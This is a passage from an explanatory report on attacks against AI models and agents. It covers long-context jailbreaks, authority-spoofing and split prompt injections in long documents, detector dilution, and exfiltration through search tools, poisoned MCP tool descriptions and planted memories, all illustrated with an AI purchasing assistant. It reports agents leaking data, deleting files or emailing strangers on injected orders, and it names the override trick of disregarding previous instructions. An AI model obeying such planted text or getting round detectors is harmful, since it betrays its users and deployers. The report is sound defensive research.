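The request's position mattered as much as the prompt's length. In prompts of 20,000 tokens, the attack worked best when the request came at the beginning and much less well when it came at the end. A browsing agent built on GPT-4o showed the same tendency. Shah and colleagues suggest that products which handle long documents should place the user's request last. This is easy for deployers to do, but a user who pastes a request and a document into the same message can still choose their order.

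The text also had to be relevant. Unrelated web-page code used as filler had far less effect on Llama 3.1 8B. This seems to conflict with the *lorem ipsum* results, but Kim and colleagues included a jailbreak instruction and put the request at the end, which could explain the difference. Neither study tested both kinds of filler with both arrangements, so it is unclear how much relevance matters in general.

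Longer prompts cost more to run, and an attacker could spend the same money on repeating a short request until the model complies. With a budget of 50,000 tokens, an attacker could send a bare request of about 100 tokens 500 times, or make about five attempts with 10,000 tokens of added text each. Shah and colleagues estimated that the five longer attempts would be more likely to produce at least one success. Their estimate leaves out the cost of writing the added text, which the attacker can reuse.

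### A confused model is less useful to the attacker

A jailbreak succeeds only if the model both stops refusing and carries out the request, and a long prompt can make it worse at carrying out the request. Shah and colleagues measured the two separately. On Mistral 7B, refusals became rarer as the prompt grew, but the success rate fell from 58 to 54.5 per cent because more of the answers were useless. With Qwen 2.5, placing the request in the middle of the text led to the fewest refusals but also the fewest successful attacks, because the model seemed to overlook the request.

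Agents can fail in more ways, because they must choose tools and use them in the right order. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and on harmless counterparts of those tasks. They used the version of each task that spells out the steps, so that the tasks would be easy without padding. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding: random tokens, fiction, encyclopaedia articles or descriptions of other tasks.

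Random padding after the task raised one model's refusal rate and lowered another's. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, refused about 5 per cent of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40 per cent with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 per cent and refused less as the padding grew. Its final rate was about 10 per cent according to the study's abstract, but about half the starting rate according to the results. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle in the test.

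Neither change clearly helped or hindered an attacker, because both models were also becoming less able to complete tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast has a context window of 2 million tokens, but its performance dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, even on harmless tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 percentage points.

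Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the additional refusals were unrelated to safety. A model that has lost track of its task may produce something that looks like a refusal, and a tester who counts only refusals would record this as an improvement. In another test with 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than at 200,000 but performed even worse.

In a small share of cases, the agent also called one or more tools before it declined to continue. If the purchasing assistant stopped only after opening a confidential contract or sending the first of several emails, the refusal would not undo those steps.

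The pump company's prompt of about 460,000 tokens is longer than any in these experiments except the single test at 800,000. The company cannot assume that its assistant will refuse harmful requests as reliably at that length as in a short chat. It also has reason to check whether the assistant still compares bids accurately.

### Requests that the model has to infer

In the attacks described so far, the harmful request appears in plain words somewhere in the prompt. An attacker can also split the request into pieces that look incomplete, then ask a neutral question that the model can answer only by combining them. For example, one piece might describe an action and another might name its target.

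Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, used this method to compare the effect of prompt length with the effect of making the model work out the request. They divided each of 100 harmful requests into two, three or four pieces. In some versions the model had to simply combine the pieces, while in the hardest it had to infer a missing idea that linked them. As a control, they also inserted each request whole. They tested the material with no added text and scattered through text from old books, at total lengths of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. Every prompt ended with the same question, which asked for a description of the procedure.

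The table shows the share of responses that an automated judge considered safe for six of the 15 models, along with the average for all 15. The columns for split requests average the results from the three ways of dividing a request.

| Model | Whole request, no added text | Whole request, 64,000 tokens | Split request, no added text | Split request, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
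| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of 15 models | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

On average, splitting the request reduced the safe share by 45 percentage points with no other text added. Adding 64,000 tokens of book text reduced it by another 13 points. When the request was whole, the same amount of text changed the safe share by only 5 points. Having to infer the request therefore mattered much more than length in this experiment, which is evidence against length being the main cause in general. Length may still have a larger effect in longer prompts, since some of the sharpest increases that Kim and colleagues saw came only near 128,000 tokens.

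Individual models differed widely from the averages. Gemini 3 Flash became much less safe in long prompts even when the request was whole, while Qwen3-next handled split requests better with more text around them. The definition of "safe" was also generous. The judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning that the response fully carried out the request, counted as unsafe. Partly useful or muddled answers therefore counted as safe.

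The newest models with success rates reported in these studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from December 2025, and OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since. The many-shot power law is based on models from 2023. The evidence that harmless or meaningless filler helps an attacker comes mainly from models no newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash. These numbers are a poor basis for predicting how a current model will perform, but they do give a company reason to test one at the prompt lengths it will use.

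### Competing explanations

If a model only copies the pattern in its prompt, harmful examples should weaken its refusals and harmless ones should not. Kim and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 8B before Meta had trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After that training, harmful examples worked less well and harmless ones worked better. Copying does not explain why harmless examples weakened the trained model's refusals.

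Shah and colleagues suggest that long prompts differ too much from the material used in safety training, where a refusal usually comes directly after a harmful request. When 20,000 tokens separate the two, the model is in a situation its training hardly covered. This would explain why an attack works best with the request at the beginning. It would also fit the agents' refusal rates, which moved in different directions, because a model in an unfamiliar situation could refuse either more or less often.

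The researchers also suggest an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each part of its input when producing the next token. Passages on the same subject as the request may draw weight away from it, while unrelated text gets little weight and so has little effect. The researchers inferred this from success rates and did not report measuring attention.

The model might have struggled with split requests just because it failed to find or combine the pieces. Fu and colleagues tested this by splitting harmless requests in the same way. GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, reconstructed between 95 and 100 per cent of them, even in 64,000 tokens of text, so something else must explain its difficulty with the harmful requests.

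GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning suggests that the model failed to recognise the harm. In prompts of 16,000 tokens, it combined the pieces without noticing that the result was harmful in 73 per cent of cases at the lowest reasoning setting, and in 13 per cent at the highest. More reasoning also helped the larger GPT-oss-120b. With 64,000 tokens of text, its share of safe responses rose from 12 per cent at low effort to 40 at medium and 63 at high. The researchers caution that the written reasoning shows an association and does not prove that better recognition caused the improvement.

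More reasoning takes more computing time, so a deployer that chooses a low reasoning setting to save money may also weaken the model's refusals. Additional safety training can strengthen refusals, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a small reasoning model that other researchers had trained to be safer. The better one gave safe responses to 82 per cent of split requests, up from 34 per cent for the original, but it also refused 41 per cent of a set of harmless prompts, up from 1.6 per cent.

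## Can an instruction hidden in a long document take over the task?

A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in a bid that a company's AI purchasing assistant reads along with five other bids and a dozen old contracts. Unlike a jailbreaker, who usually writes the whole prompt, the supplier controls only that bid. The prompt's length could hurt the supplier's chances, because a short instruction may have little influence among hundreds of thousands of tokens. The length could also help the supplier if it causes the company's defences to miss the instruction.

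### Attacks on four office tasks

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from four tasks that organisations already give to language models. The model rates a scientific paper from 1 to 9, decides whether a job applicant is qualified, summarises an email thread and drafts a reply, or decides whether to approve a code change. The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 documents for each task and also used real documents, including papers that the ICLR machine-learning conference had rejected and emails from the energy company Enron. The inputs ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, while most earlier benchmarks for injections used a few hundred at most. They were still much shorter than the purchasing assistant's prompt of about 460,000 tokens.

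Each attack had a goal suited to the document. An attack succeeded if the model gave the paper an 8 or 9, called the applicant qualified, put the attacker's link in its email summary, or approved the code. A model may do some of these things anyway, so the researchers also measured how often each happened without an attack.

Five of the six hand-written attacks came from earlier work and used tricks such as telling the model to disregard its previous instructions. The sixth, which the researchers call authority spoofing, presents the injected text as coming from someone with power over the decision, such as the conference's organisers or a hiring manager. The next table compares authority spoofing with an attack that combines the earlier tricks. The attacker had one attempt per document and did not adapt the text to the model's responses.

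| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no attack | Llama 3.1 8B, earlier tricks | Llama 3.1 8B, authority spoofing | GPT-4.1, no attack | GPT-4.1, earlier tricks | GPT-4.1, authority spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 3% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 60% | 79% |
| Résumé screening | 7% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 29% | 98% |
| Email summary | 0% | 25% | 70% | 0% | 2% | 68% |
| Code review | 13% | 33% | 87% | 27% | 41% | 86% |

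With 100 documents per task, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points. The earlier tricks had a clear effect on GPT-4.1 in paper review and a much weaker one on the other three tasks, while authority spoofing worked on all four. It also worked on newer models. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded in 61 per cent of cases on GPT-5.6 and 98 per cent on the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 8 and 10 per cent without an attack.

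The result for GPT-5.6 is surprising because Kurakin and colleagues reported that pre-written injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. But the two studies had different goals. Kurakin and colleagues tried to make the model call a tool unrelated to the user's request, while Liu and colleagues tried to get a more favourable verdict on the document the user had asked about. Liu and colleagues' injected text for papers also made false claims about the paper's merits, so some of the high ratings may have come from a model accepting these claims rather than obeying an instruction. In either case, a dishonest bid would move up the shortlist, but a model that has learned to ignore instructions in documents could still accept a false claim in one.

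On real documents, authority spoofing succeeded every time in paper review, email summary and code review, but only 42 per cent of the time on résumés. The synthetic résumés had therefore made the attack look much more reliable than it was. The tests show that injected text can change a model's judgement, but because none of them gave the model tools, they don't show whether it can make an agent take an action such as emailing a contract to a stranger.

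The researchers also tried an automated attack that uses the model's internal calculations to improve the injected text. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 81 per cent of the time for emails and 92 per cent for code, compared with 70 and 87 per cent for the hand-written version. An attacker without access to the model's internals could do nearly as well with the hand-written version.

### Defences that had passed shorter tests

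Liu and colleagues then tested defences that had done well on short inputs. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further to resist injections. SecInfer uses extra computation while the model answers. If a detector flags a document, PromptLocate looks for the injected passage and deletes it before the model reads the rest. The researchers compared these defences with simpler measures, such as adding a warning to the prompt or repeating the user's task after the document.

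The next table gives the attack success rates. Open-Prompt-Injection consists of short language tasks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents that use tools. The last column is the average rate across the four tasks with long documents.

| Defence | Open-Prompt-Injection | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 61% | 28% | 98% |
| Warning in the prompt | 59% | 61% | 27% | 98% |
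| Task repeated after the document | 61% | 62% | 28% | 96% |
| SecInfer | 0% | 1% | 0% | 91% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 78% |
| PromptLocate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45% |

A company that chose MetaSecAlign 8B for its results on the short benchmarks would have had little protection on these documents. On real résumés, the attack succeeded every time against MetaSecAlign, compared with 42 per cent of the time with no defence. With PromptLocate, the attack succeeded between 23 and 31 per cent of the time on real résumés, emails and code, but 87 per cent of the time on real papers.

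Liu and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks overestimate how well defences work, and the table supports that. It provides much weaker evidence that length caused the failures, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks. For example, an instruction to call an unrelated tool stands out more than a recommendation to accept the paper under review.

The attacks may also have differed. According to the paper's text, the comparison used the combination of earlier tricks throughout, but the figures for long documents match the average results for authority spoofing. The text also gives PromptLocate's failure rate as 74 per cent, while the table gives 45 per cent. The row without a defence is supposed to describe Llama 3.1 8B, but its attack success rates match those of Qwen3-8B. These discrepancies make the exact size of the gap uncertain. The defence tests also relied mainly on one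 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers caution that their results may not apply to the stronger 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign.

### Separating length from everything else

An experiment in the appendix deals with some of these problems. Liu and colleagues kept the paper, the attack and the model the same but varied how much of the paper the model read: the abstract, the abstract with two other sections, or the full paper.

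Against MetaSecAlign 8B, the attack success rate was 0 per cent with the abstract, 2 per cent with two more sections and 78 per cent with the full paper. Against PromptLocate, the rates were 13, 19 and 45 per cent. Against SecInfer, the attack succeeded in 92 per cent of cases with the abstract alone. Because SecInfer failed just as badly on this short text as on the long documents, the task or the attack, rather than document length, must explain why it did so much worse on those documents than on the short benchmarks.

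The row of results for the full paper has another labelling problem. The experiment covered only paper review, but all seven figures in the row equal the averages over the four tasks. Elsewhere in the study, the paper-review figures are 100 per cent for MetaSecAlign and 56 per cent for PromptLocate. If those are correct, both defences weakened even more as the text grew. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that additional harmless text can weaken these two defences on one task, against one attack. It doesn't show why, but the researchers mention dilution and the position of the injected text as possible reasons.

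The instruction's position also affected how often it succeeded. On Llama 3.1 8B without a defence, an instruction in the first line of the code succeeded in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent in the middle and 87 per cent in the last line. For emails, the rate was 62 per cent at the beginning and about 70 per cent further on. Shah and colleagues found the reverse for jailbreaks. A later position may help an injection because the injected text is then closer to the model's answer.

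Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, tested the effect of length with 694 pairs of cases, each pair sharing a question and answer. The short cases used a brief encyclopaedia-style passage. For the long set, LC-Inj-SQuAD, the researchers kept each sentence that contained the answer and had GPT-5.4-mini write more text on the same topic before and after it, to an average of 4,032 words. The injected instructions were meant to make the model do another task, such as writing an advertisement, instead of answering the question.

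Without a defence, document length made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. Averaged over five pre-written attacks, the success rate stayed at 87 per cent on Llama 3.2 3B, rose from 70 to 76 per cent on Llama 3.1 70B and fell from 76 to 73 per cent on Qwen3 30B. Two defences that add a warning to the prompt became much weaker in longer documents, where the attack success rate rose from 43 to 81 per cent with one and from 51 to 80 per cent with the other. Repeating the user's question after the document worked slightly better in longer documents, perhaps because the repeated question stays next to the answer regardless of length.

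These pairs suggest that longer documents do not make a model much more likely to follow an injected instruction, though they do make some defences less effective. However, the long versions are only 4,000 words, much shorter than a single 80-page bid.

The researchers' own defence, MINE, keeps the sentences most relevant to the user's question and discards the rest before the model reads anything. Pre-written attacks succeeded against it at most 3.3 per cent of the time in every test, at both lengths. It was weaker against an attack designed around it, which placed two passages on the document's own topic at opposite ends of the text. With Llama 3.1 70B as the model, this attack succeeded in 5 per cent of short cases and 23 per cent of long ones. Repeating the question, a defence that had seemed to benefit from length, also became weaker, with the attack success rate rising from 16 to 40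 per cent.

Relevance is also an unreliable way to filter out hidden instructions in purchasing. A filter that keeps only relevant sentences could remove an instruction to write an advertisement when the user has asked about history. But it might well keep an instruction to rank one bid first when the user has asked for a comparison of bids, because the instruction is closely related to the request.

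### Dilution

Many companies also put a detector in front of the model. Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on the long documents, and most were unusable. Two flagged every harmless document, and two others missed every attack. Meta's Prompt Guard raised few false alarms but missed between 37 and 98 per cent of attacks, depending on the task. Its successor caught nearly all attacks but flagged between 41 and 95 per cent of harmless documents.

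Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, studied how text length affects detectors of harmful content, such as dangerous requests and toxic language. They did not test detectors of injected instructions. They surrounded short passages already labelled safe or unsafe with harmless text from Wikipedia, making texts of 256 to 32,768 words. By Google's ratio of words to tokens, the longest texts are between 41,000 and 55,000 tokens.

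The main measure was recall, the share of unsafe texts that a detector flags. Averaged over 15 detector configurations, recall fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and the longest texts, while the share of safe texts correctly passed fell by only about 1 point.

Individual detectors varied widely around the averages. Recall fell from 84 to 69 per cent for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, and from 86 per cent to nearly zero for WildGuard. As length increased, some detectors passed more safe texts and others passed fewer. This was partly because a few stopped giving answers in the required format, which the researchers counted as errors.

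Adding Wikipedia text makes the input longer and the harmful passage a smaller share of it. To separate these two effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the whole input. These texts were just as long but entirely harmful, so dilution could not explain any loss of recall.

The detectors' recall fell from 85 to 68 per cent with repeated passages and from 76 to 25 per cent with Wikipedia text. About 18 points of the 51-point fall would therefore have happened without dilution, and the shrinking share of harmful text would account for the other 33 or so. This split is approximate because repetition also puts copies of the passage at the beginning and the end, where the detectors were better at finding it. In prompts of about 16,000 words, recall was 31 points higher for a passage at either end than for one further inside.

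The supplier gains a further advantage by placing an instruction in the middle of a document, where it can influence a model at least as much as at the beginning and where these detectors were weakest. But injection detectors may have different weak spots, because an injected instruction can look harmless.

Shah and colleagues suggested that surrounding text draws a model's attention away from a harmful request. Chen and colleagues measured this in six detectors. In the longest texts, the harmful passage received between a third and a fifth of the attention it received in the shortest. When the researchers hid the surrounding Wikipedia text, recall rose from 48 to 70 per cent. Increasing attention on the passage eightfold in a few selected parts of each detector raised recall by only 6 points. Reduced attention probably explains some of the loss in recall, but the small gain suggests that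 these parts of the detectors do not account for most of it.

Detectors were about 2 to 4 points better at finding a harmful passage when the added text was on the same subject. In the jailbreak experiments, related text had made the model more likely to comply, so an attacker who uses it to influence the model may also make the harmful passage slightly easier to detect.

### Checking a document in pieces

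The obvious remedy for dilution is to cut the document into pieces and check each separately. A 50-word instruction makes up a tiny part of an 80-page bid but more than a third of a 128-word piece. If the detector flags any piece, the company holds back the whole document.

Chen and colleagues tried this with pieces of 64 to 512 words. For each detector and text length, they used the setting that had worked best in earlier trials, and they checked the pieces only if the detector had passed the whole text. Across six detectors, average recall rose from 74 to 100 per cent on many-shot jailbreaks and from 65 to 81 per cent on prompts built with the method of Shah and colleagues.

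False alarms on the main set of tests also rose, from 17 to 29 per cent. A detector that makes a mistake on any piece raises a false alarm for the whole document, so the risk grows with the number of pieces. If the detector wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n pieces is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless pieces, it has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of flagging a harmless document of 100 pieces. The next table applies this formula to other rates and lengths. The last row covers all six bids together, assuming each has 100 pieces.

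| Number of pieces | 1% false alarms per piece | 0.1% per piece | 0.01% per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 45% | 6% |

If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of pieces, the purchasing department could expect it to flag about four of six honest bids. Someone would have to read the flagged passages, and after a few weeks of false alarms that person might start to approve them without looking. To flag only 1 per cent of honest bids, the company would need a detector that wrongly flags one piece in 10,000. It could adjust the detector to raise fewer alarms, but then it would miss more attacks.

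Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A detector that mistakes a safety warning for an attack may make the same mistake throughout a technical manual and never in a price list. False alarms would then cluster in fewer documents. In the extreme case, the detector would flag every piece of one document in 100 and nothing in the other 99, so the false-alarm rate per document would be 1 per cent. A company can measure its own rate per document by running the detector on old bids that it knows to be harmless.

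The false-alarm rate in the Wikipedia tests may also underestimate the rate for business documents. Chen and colleagues first removed every Wikipedia passage that any of a group of detectors flagged as unsafe. Business documents are not filtered this way, so they probably contain more passages that trigger false alarms.

Liu and colleagues also split their long documents into pieces and ran injection detectors on each piece. With smaller pieces, the detectors missed fewer attacks but raised many more false alarms, while larger pieces had the opposite effect for most detectors. No detector balanced the two errors well at any size they tried. Several had already flagged most harmless documents when reading them whole, and splitting the documents gave them more chances to raise a false alarm.

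### Instructions in several parts

Checking in pieces works only if at least one piece contains something a detector can recognise. Fu and colleagues had shown that users can get around a model's refusals by splitting a harmful request into parts. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to injections against agents.

The attack split each instruction into two parts, neither meant to be enough on its own, and placed them in about 8,000 tokens of other text. A general cue at the end told the agent to combine the parts and act on the result, without naming the action or its target. A program then tried the attack on the agent, examined what the agent had done, and reworded the parts and the cue. It could repeat this until the attack worked, for up to 129 runs per case.

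The researchers tested seven models as agents with access to email, GitHub or the workplace chat service Slack. The attacker's goals were to steal data, delete it, or damage someone's reputation. They tested each model on 81 combinations of user task and attacker goal. For comparison, they also ran an adaptive attack that used the same kind of search but kept the instruction in one piece and added no other text.

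| Model | Instruction kept whole | Instruction split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10% | 72% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 54% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37% | 91% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 24% | 73% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% |

Another automated attack, which kept the instruction whole, did better than splitting it on GPT-4.1, at 67 per cent, and on Ministral, at 84 per cent. Split instructions succeeded in only 5 per cent of cases on average when no program had adapted them to the agent. A supplier would therefore need many trial runs on a similar agent, and the result might still fail on the pump company's own.

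The two attacks in the table differ both in how much text was added and in whether the instruction was split. To separate the two effects, Lee and colleagues ran further tests on the four models with the largest gains. With 8,000 tokens of added text in both attacks, the whole instruction succeeded in 25 per cent of cases and the split one in 75 per cent. Without added text, the whole instruction succeeded in 29 per cent of cases and the split one never did. The added text was essential to the split attack but did not help the other one. The agent may recognise the attack more easily when the parts and the cue are next to each other, but the experiment did not test this.

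The results for GPT-5.6-Luna are much lower than the 61 per cent that Liu and colleagues found on GPT-5.6. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and their hidden instructions were different. Deleting a user's files is easier to recognise as unauthorised than giving a paper a high rating.

A detector that checks one piece at a time would check the two parts separately. If one part mentions a document and the other a recipient, each can look like an ordinary sentence in a business email. A detector sensitive enough to flag such sentences would also flag many legitimate ones. Larger pieces could contain both parts, but dilution would again be a problem. The main experiments included no detectors, so the failure of piecewise checking is inferred from how the attack works and has not been measured.

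The cue is probably the easiest piece to detect, because it has to tell the agent to do something. The researchers took attacks that had worked on four models and removed both parts of the instruction, and the cue alone never succeeded. When they kept the cue and one part, the success rate ranged from zero to 29 per cent, depending on the model and the application. Some parts therefore contained enough of the instruction for the agent to guess the rest, and a detector might have been able to recognise those.

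The parts do not have to be in the same document either. In another test, the agent received them through separate tool calls, as if a supplier had put one in a bid and the other in a later email. This version of the attack repeated each part three times and added an introductory text. On average, it succeeded in 41 per cent of cases with 8,000 tokens of other text and 48 per cent with 16,000. With 16,000 tokens, it succeeded in 96 per cent of cases on Ministral, 78 per cent on GPT-5.1 and none on GPT-5.6-Luna.

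## What do tools, connectors and memory add to the attack surface?

An agent reads much more than the documents its user gives it, such as a bid written by a dishonest supplier. The purchasing assistant loads descriptions of its tools and notes from earlier sessions before the employee types anything. While it works, it also reads web pages, search results and messages from other software. Any of this text can contain an injected instruction, and several of the tools can send information outside the company.

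### One task, step by step

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to compare the six bids, check that each supplier's quality certificate is still valid, and email a shortlist to the purchasing committee. The table lists the text that enters the context window at each step.

| Step | Text added to the context | Who could have planted an instruction in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The session starts | Tool descriptions and stored memories | The makers of the connectors, and anyone whose text the assistant read in an earlier session |
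| 2. The employee makes the request | The request | Anyone whose text the employee pasted into it |
| 3. The assistant opens the bids | Documents, including scanned drawings and other images | The suppliers |
| 4. It searches the archive | Old contracts | Earlier suppliers |
| 5. It looks up the certificates | Web pages | The sites' owners, and anyone who can post there |
| 6. It asks the finance department's agent for a credit check | The other agent's message | Anyone whose text that agent has read |
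| 7. It sends the shortlist | The email tool's confirmation | Whoever controls the email connector |

An instruction on a web page read in step 5 has no effect on the first four steps, but it stays in the prompt and can influence the credit check, the ranking and the choice of recipients. An instruction in a tool description or a stored memory can affect all seven steps.

Messages between agents are a risk because the receiving agent may treat another agent's output as trustworthy. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* gives the example of a compromised research agent that hides instructions in its report, causing a financial agent to make unintended trades.

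Information and harm can leave by fewer routes:

| Way out | What the attacker gains | Must a person act? |
|---|---|---|
| Email or chat message | Anything the agent can read, sent to an address of the attacker's choice | No |
| Link in an answer | Data written into the web address | Yes, by clicking |
| Image that loads automatically, as in EchoLeak | Data written into the image's address | No |
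| Search query or request for a web page | Data written into the query or address | No |
| Change to a record | Altered bank details, for example, or data copied to a place that outsiders can read | No |

### A search tool can also send data

A web search tool can leak data even though it only reads pages, because every request sends text to whoever runs the site. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, built an agent that could only retrieve web pages and search a company's internal knowledge base. They hid instructions in a blog post, as white text on a white background, to look up a confidential detail of a fictional project and then request a web page whose address contained it. When the user asked for a summary of the post, the agent followed the instructions, and the request went to a server the researchers ran.

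The test used 89 versions of the instruction, each in 12 forms, such as reworded, encoded or translated into Hindi. This gave 1,068 attempts per model, each run once, with no defence other than the model's own training. The table shows 11 of the 28 models.

| Model | Size in billions of parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Not published | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 28.3% |
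| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 14.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 | 10.1% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 70 | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 685 | 1.9% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 21 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 8 | 0.3% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 406 | 0.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 117 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not published | 0% |

Six models never leaked the secret, including GPT-5-nano and two small Amazon models. Rall and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its resistance. Models from the same developer tended to have similar scores. The researchers attribute this to training, in particular to the instruction hierarchy that OpenAI teaches its models. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

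As with jailbreaks, a model can score low because it fails to carry out the attack or because it resists it. A small model may have failed to find the secret or put it into the address correctly, while a large one may have recognised the attack. If both happened, they could have offset each other and hidden a real effect of model size.

Disguising the instruction lowered the success rate, because models were less able to follow heavily altered text. The most successful attacks were undisguised, and some had been public since 2023. All the attacks were written in advance, so an adaptive attack might still succeed where these scored zero. The models are also at least a year old, and Grok 4 has since had several successors.

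### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

Companies used to write separate software for each connector. In late 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors, and within a year developers had published tens of thousands of MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to a model. As Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *MCPTox*, the assistant's software first connects to each server and retrieves the names of its tools, with a description of each in ordinary language. It then loads these into the model's context, often into the system prompt alongside the deployer's standing instructions.

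A tool description is useful only if it influences the model. It may specify, for example, that dates must have four-digit years or that the model should look up a customer's number before opening an account. Because the model is meant to follow such text, it may also follow a malicious instruction that an attacker writes into the description. This attack is called tool poisoning. *MCP-ITP* (2026) credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, of the security company Invariant Labs, with first revealing how serious it was for MCP.

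A poisoned tool's description can do harm even if the tool never runs. Suppose the pump company adds a free currency converter whose description includes a false rule about who must receive a copy of every email. The assistant may never convert a currency, but it could still send its next shortlist to a stranger, using a genuine email tool with the right permissions.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers. They used language models to help write 1,348 cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned description. They placed the description in the system prompt beside the server's real tools and recorded which tool the model called and with what parameters. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a real tool to carry out the attacker's action.

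Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini did worst, at 72.8 per cent. Attempts to change a detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded in 46.7 per cent of cases. Attempts to trigger an unrelated call succeeded less often, in 36.7 per cent of cases when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function and 26.7 per cent when the user asked for something else.

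Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3 per cent. In most failed attacks, the model ignored the planted rule. In another 18.9 per cent, it tried to call the poisoned tool itself. The researchers did not count this as a successful attack, but a company is unlikely to consider it safe.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is stronger for reasoning than for model size. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3 8B raised the attack success rate from 14 to 42 per cent, and the three larger Qwen3 models showed similar increases. But the rate did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, it was 42, 27, 59 and 51 per cent for the 8-, 14-, 32- and 235-billion-parameter versions. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that more reasoning helped models refuse harmful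 requests that were split up. The results may differ because a poisoned tool description can look like another rule to apply, with nothing in it that a reasoning model would recognise as harmful.

Injected instructions written for documents work poorly when moved into tool descriptions. When Wang and colleagues tried this with some from an older benchmark, the success rate fell to almost zero. They suggest this is because a tool result is the latest thing the model has read, while a tool description is one of many in a long list and needs to specify when its rule applies.

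All the models in MCPTox date from 2025 or earlier, but in 2026 other researchers confirmed attacks through tool descriptions on Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Checking a description at installation is not enough, because the server's operator can change it later. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) discusses such changes, which are usually called "rug pulls".

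A connector can be dangerous even when its description is accurate, as Willison's GitHub example showed. Help Net Security reports that someone hid instructions in a GitHub "issue", such as a bug report. When an agent read the issue through an MCP server, the instructions led it to take data from private repositories. In another case, a software package posing as an email connector secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. That attack was in the package's code and did not depend on deceiving a model.

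### Memories that outlast the task

An instruction injected in a bid normally disappears from the context when the session ends. But many assistants now keep notes between sessions so that users do not have to repeat their preferences, and an attacker can try to get an instruction into those notes.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack through memory on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email containing an instruction. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, the instruction enters the assistant's memory, where it has no visible effect. Weeks later, when the user asks for advice about tax or a medical appointment, the instruction returns to the context and the assistant emails the user's personal details to the attacker.

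A program wrote the emails, tried them on a copy of the assistant and revised them for up to 40 rounds. The researchers then tested the best email on conversations it had not been tuned on, with 100 harmless sessions between the planting and the trigger. They compared four kinds of memory. They tested GPT-5 with the emails tuned against GPT-5-mini, without revising them further.

| Memory | What returns to the context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
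|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of notes kept by the agent | The whole list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Facts extracted by a second model | The ten most relevant facts | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable record of conversations | The eight most relevant passages | 85% | 80% | 70% |
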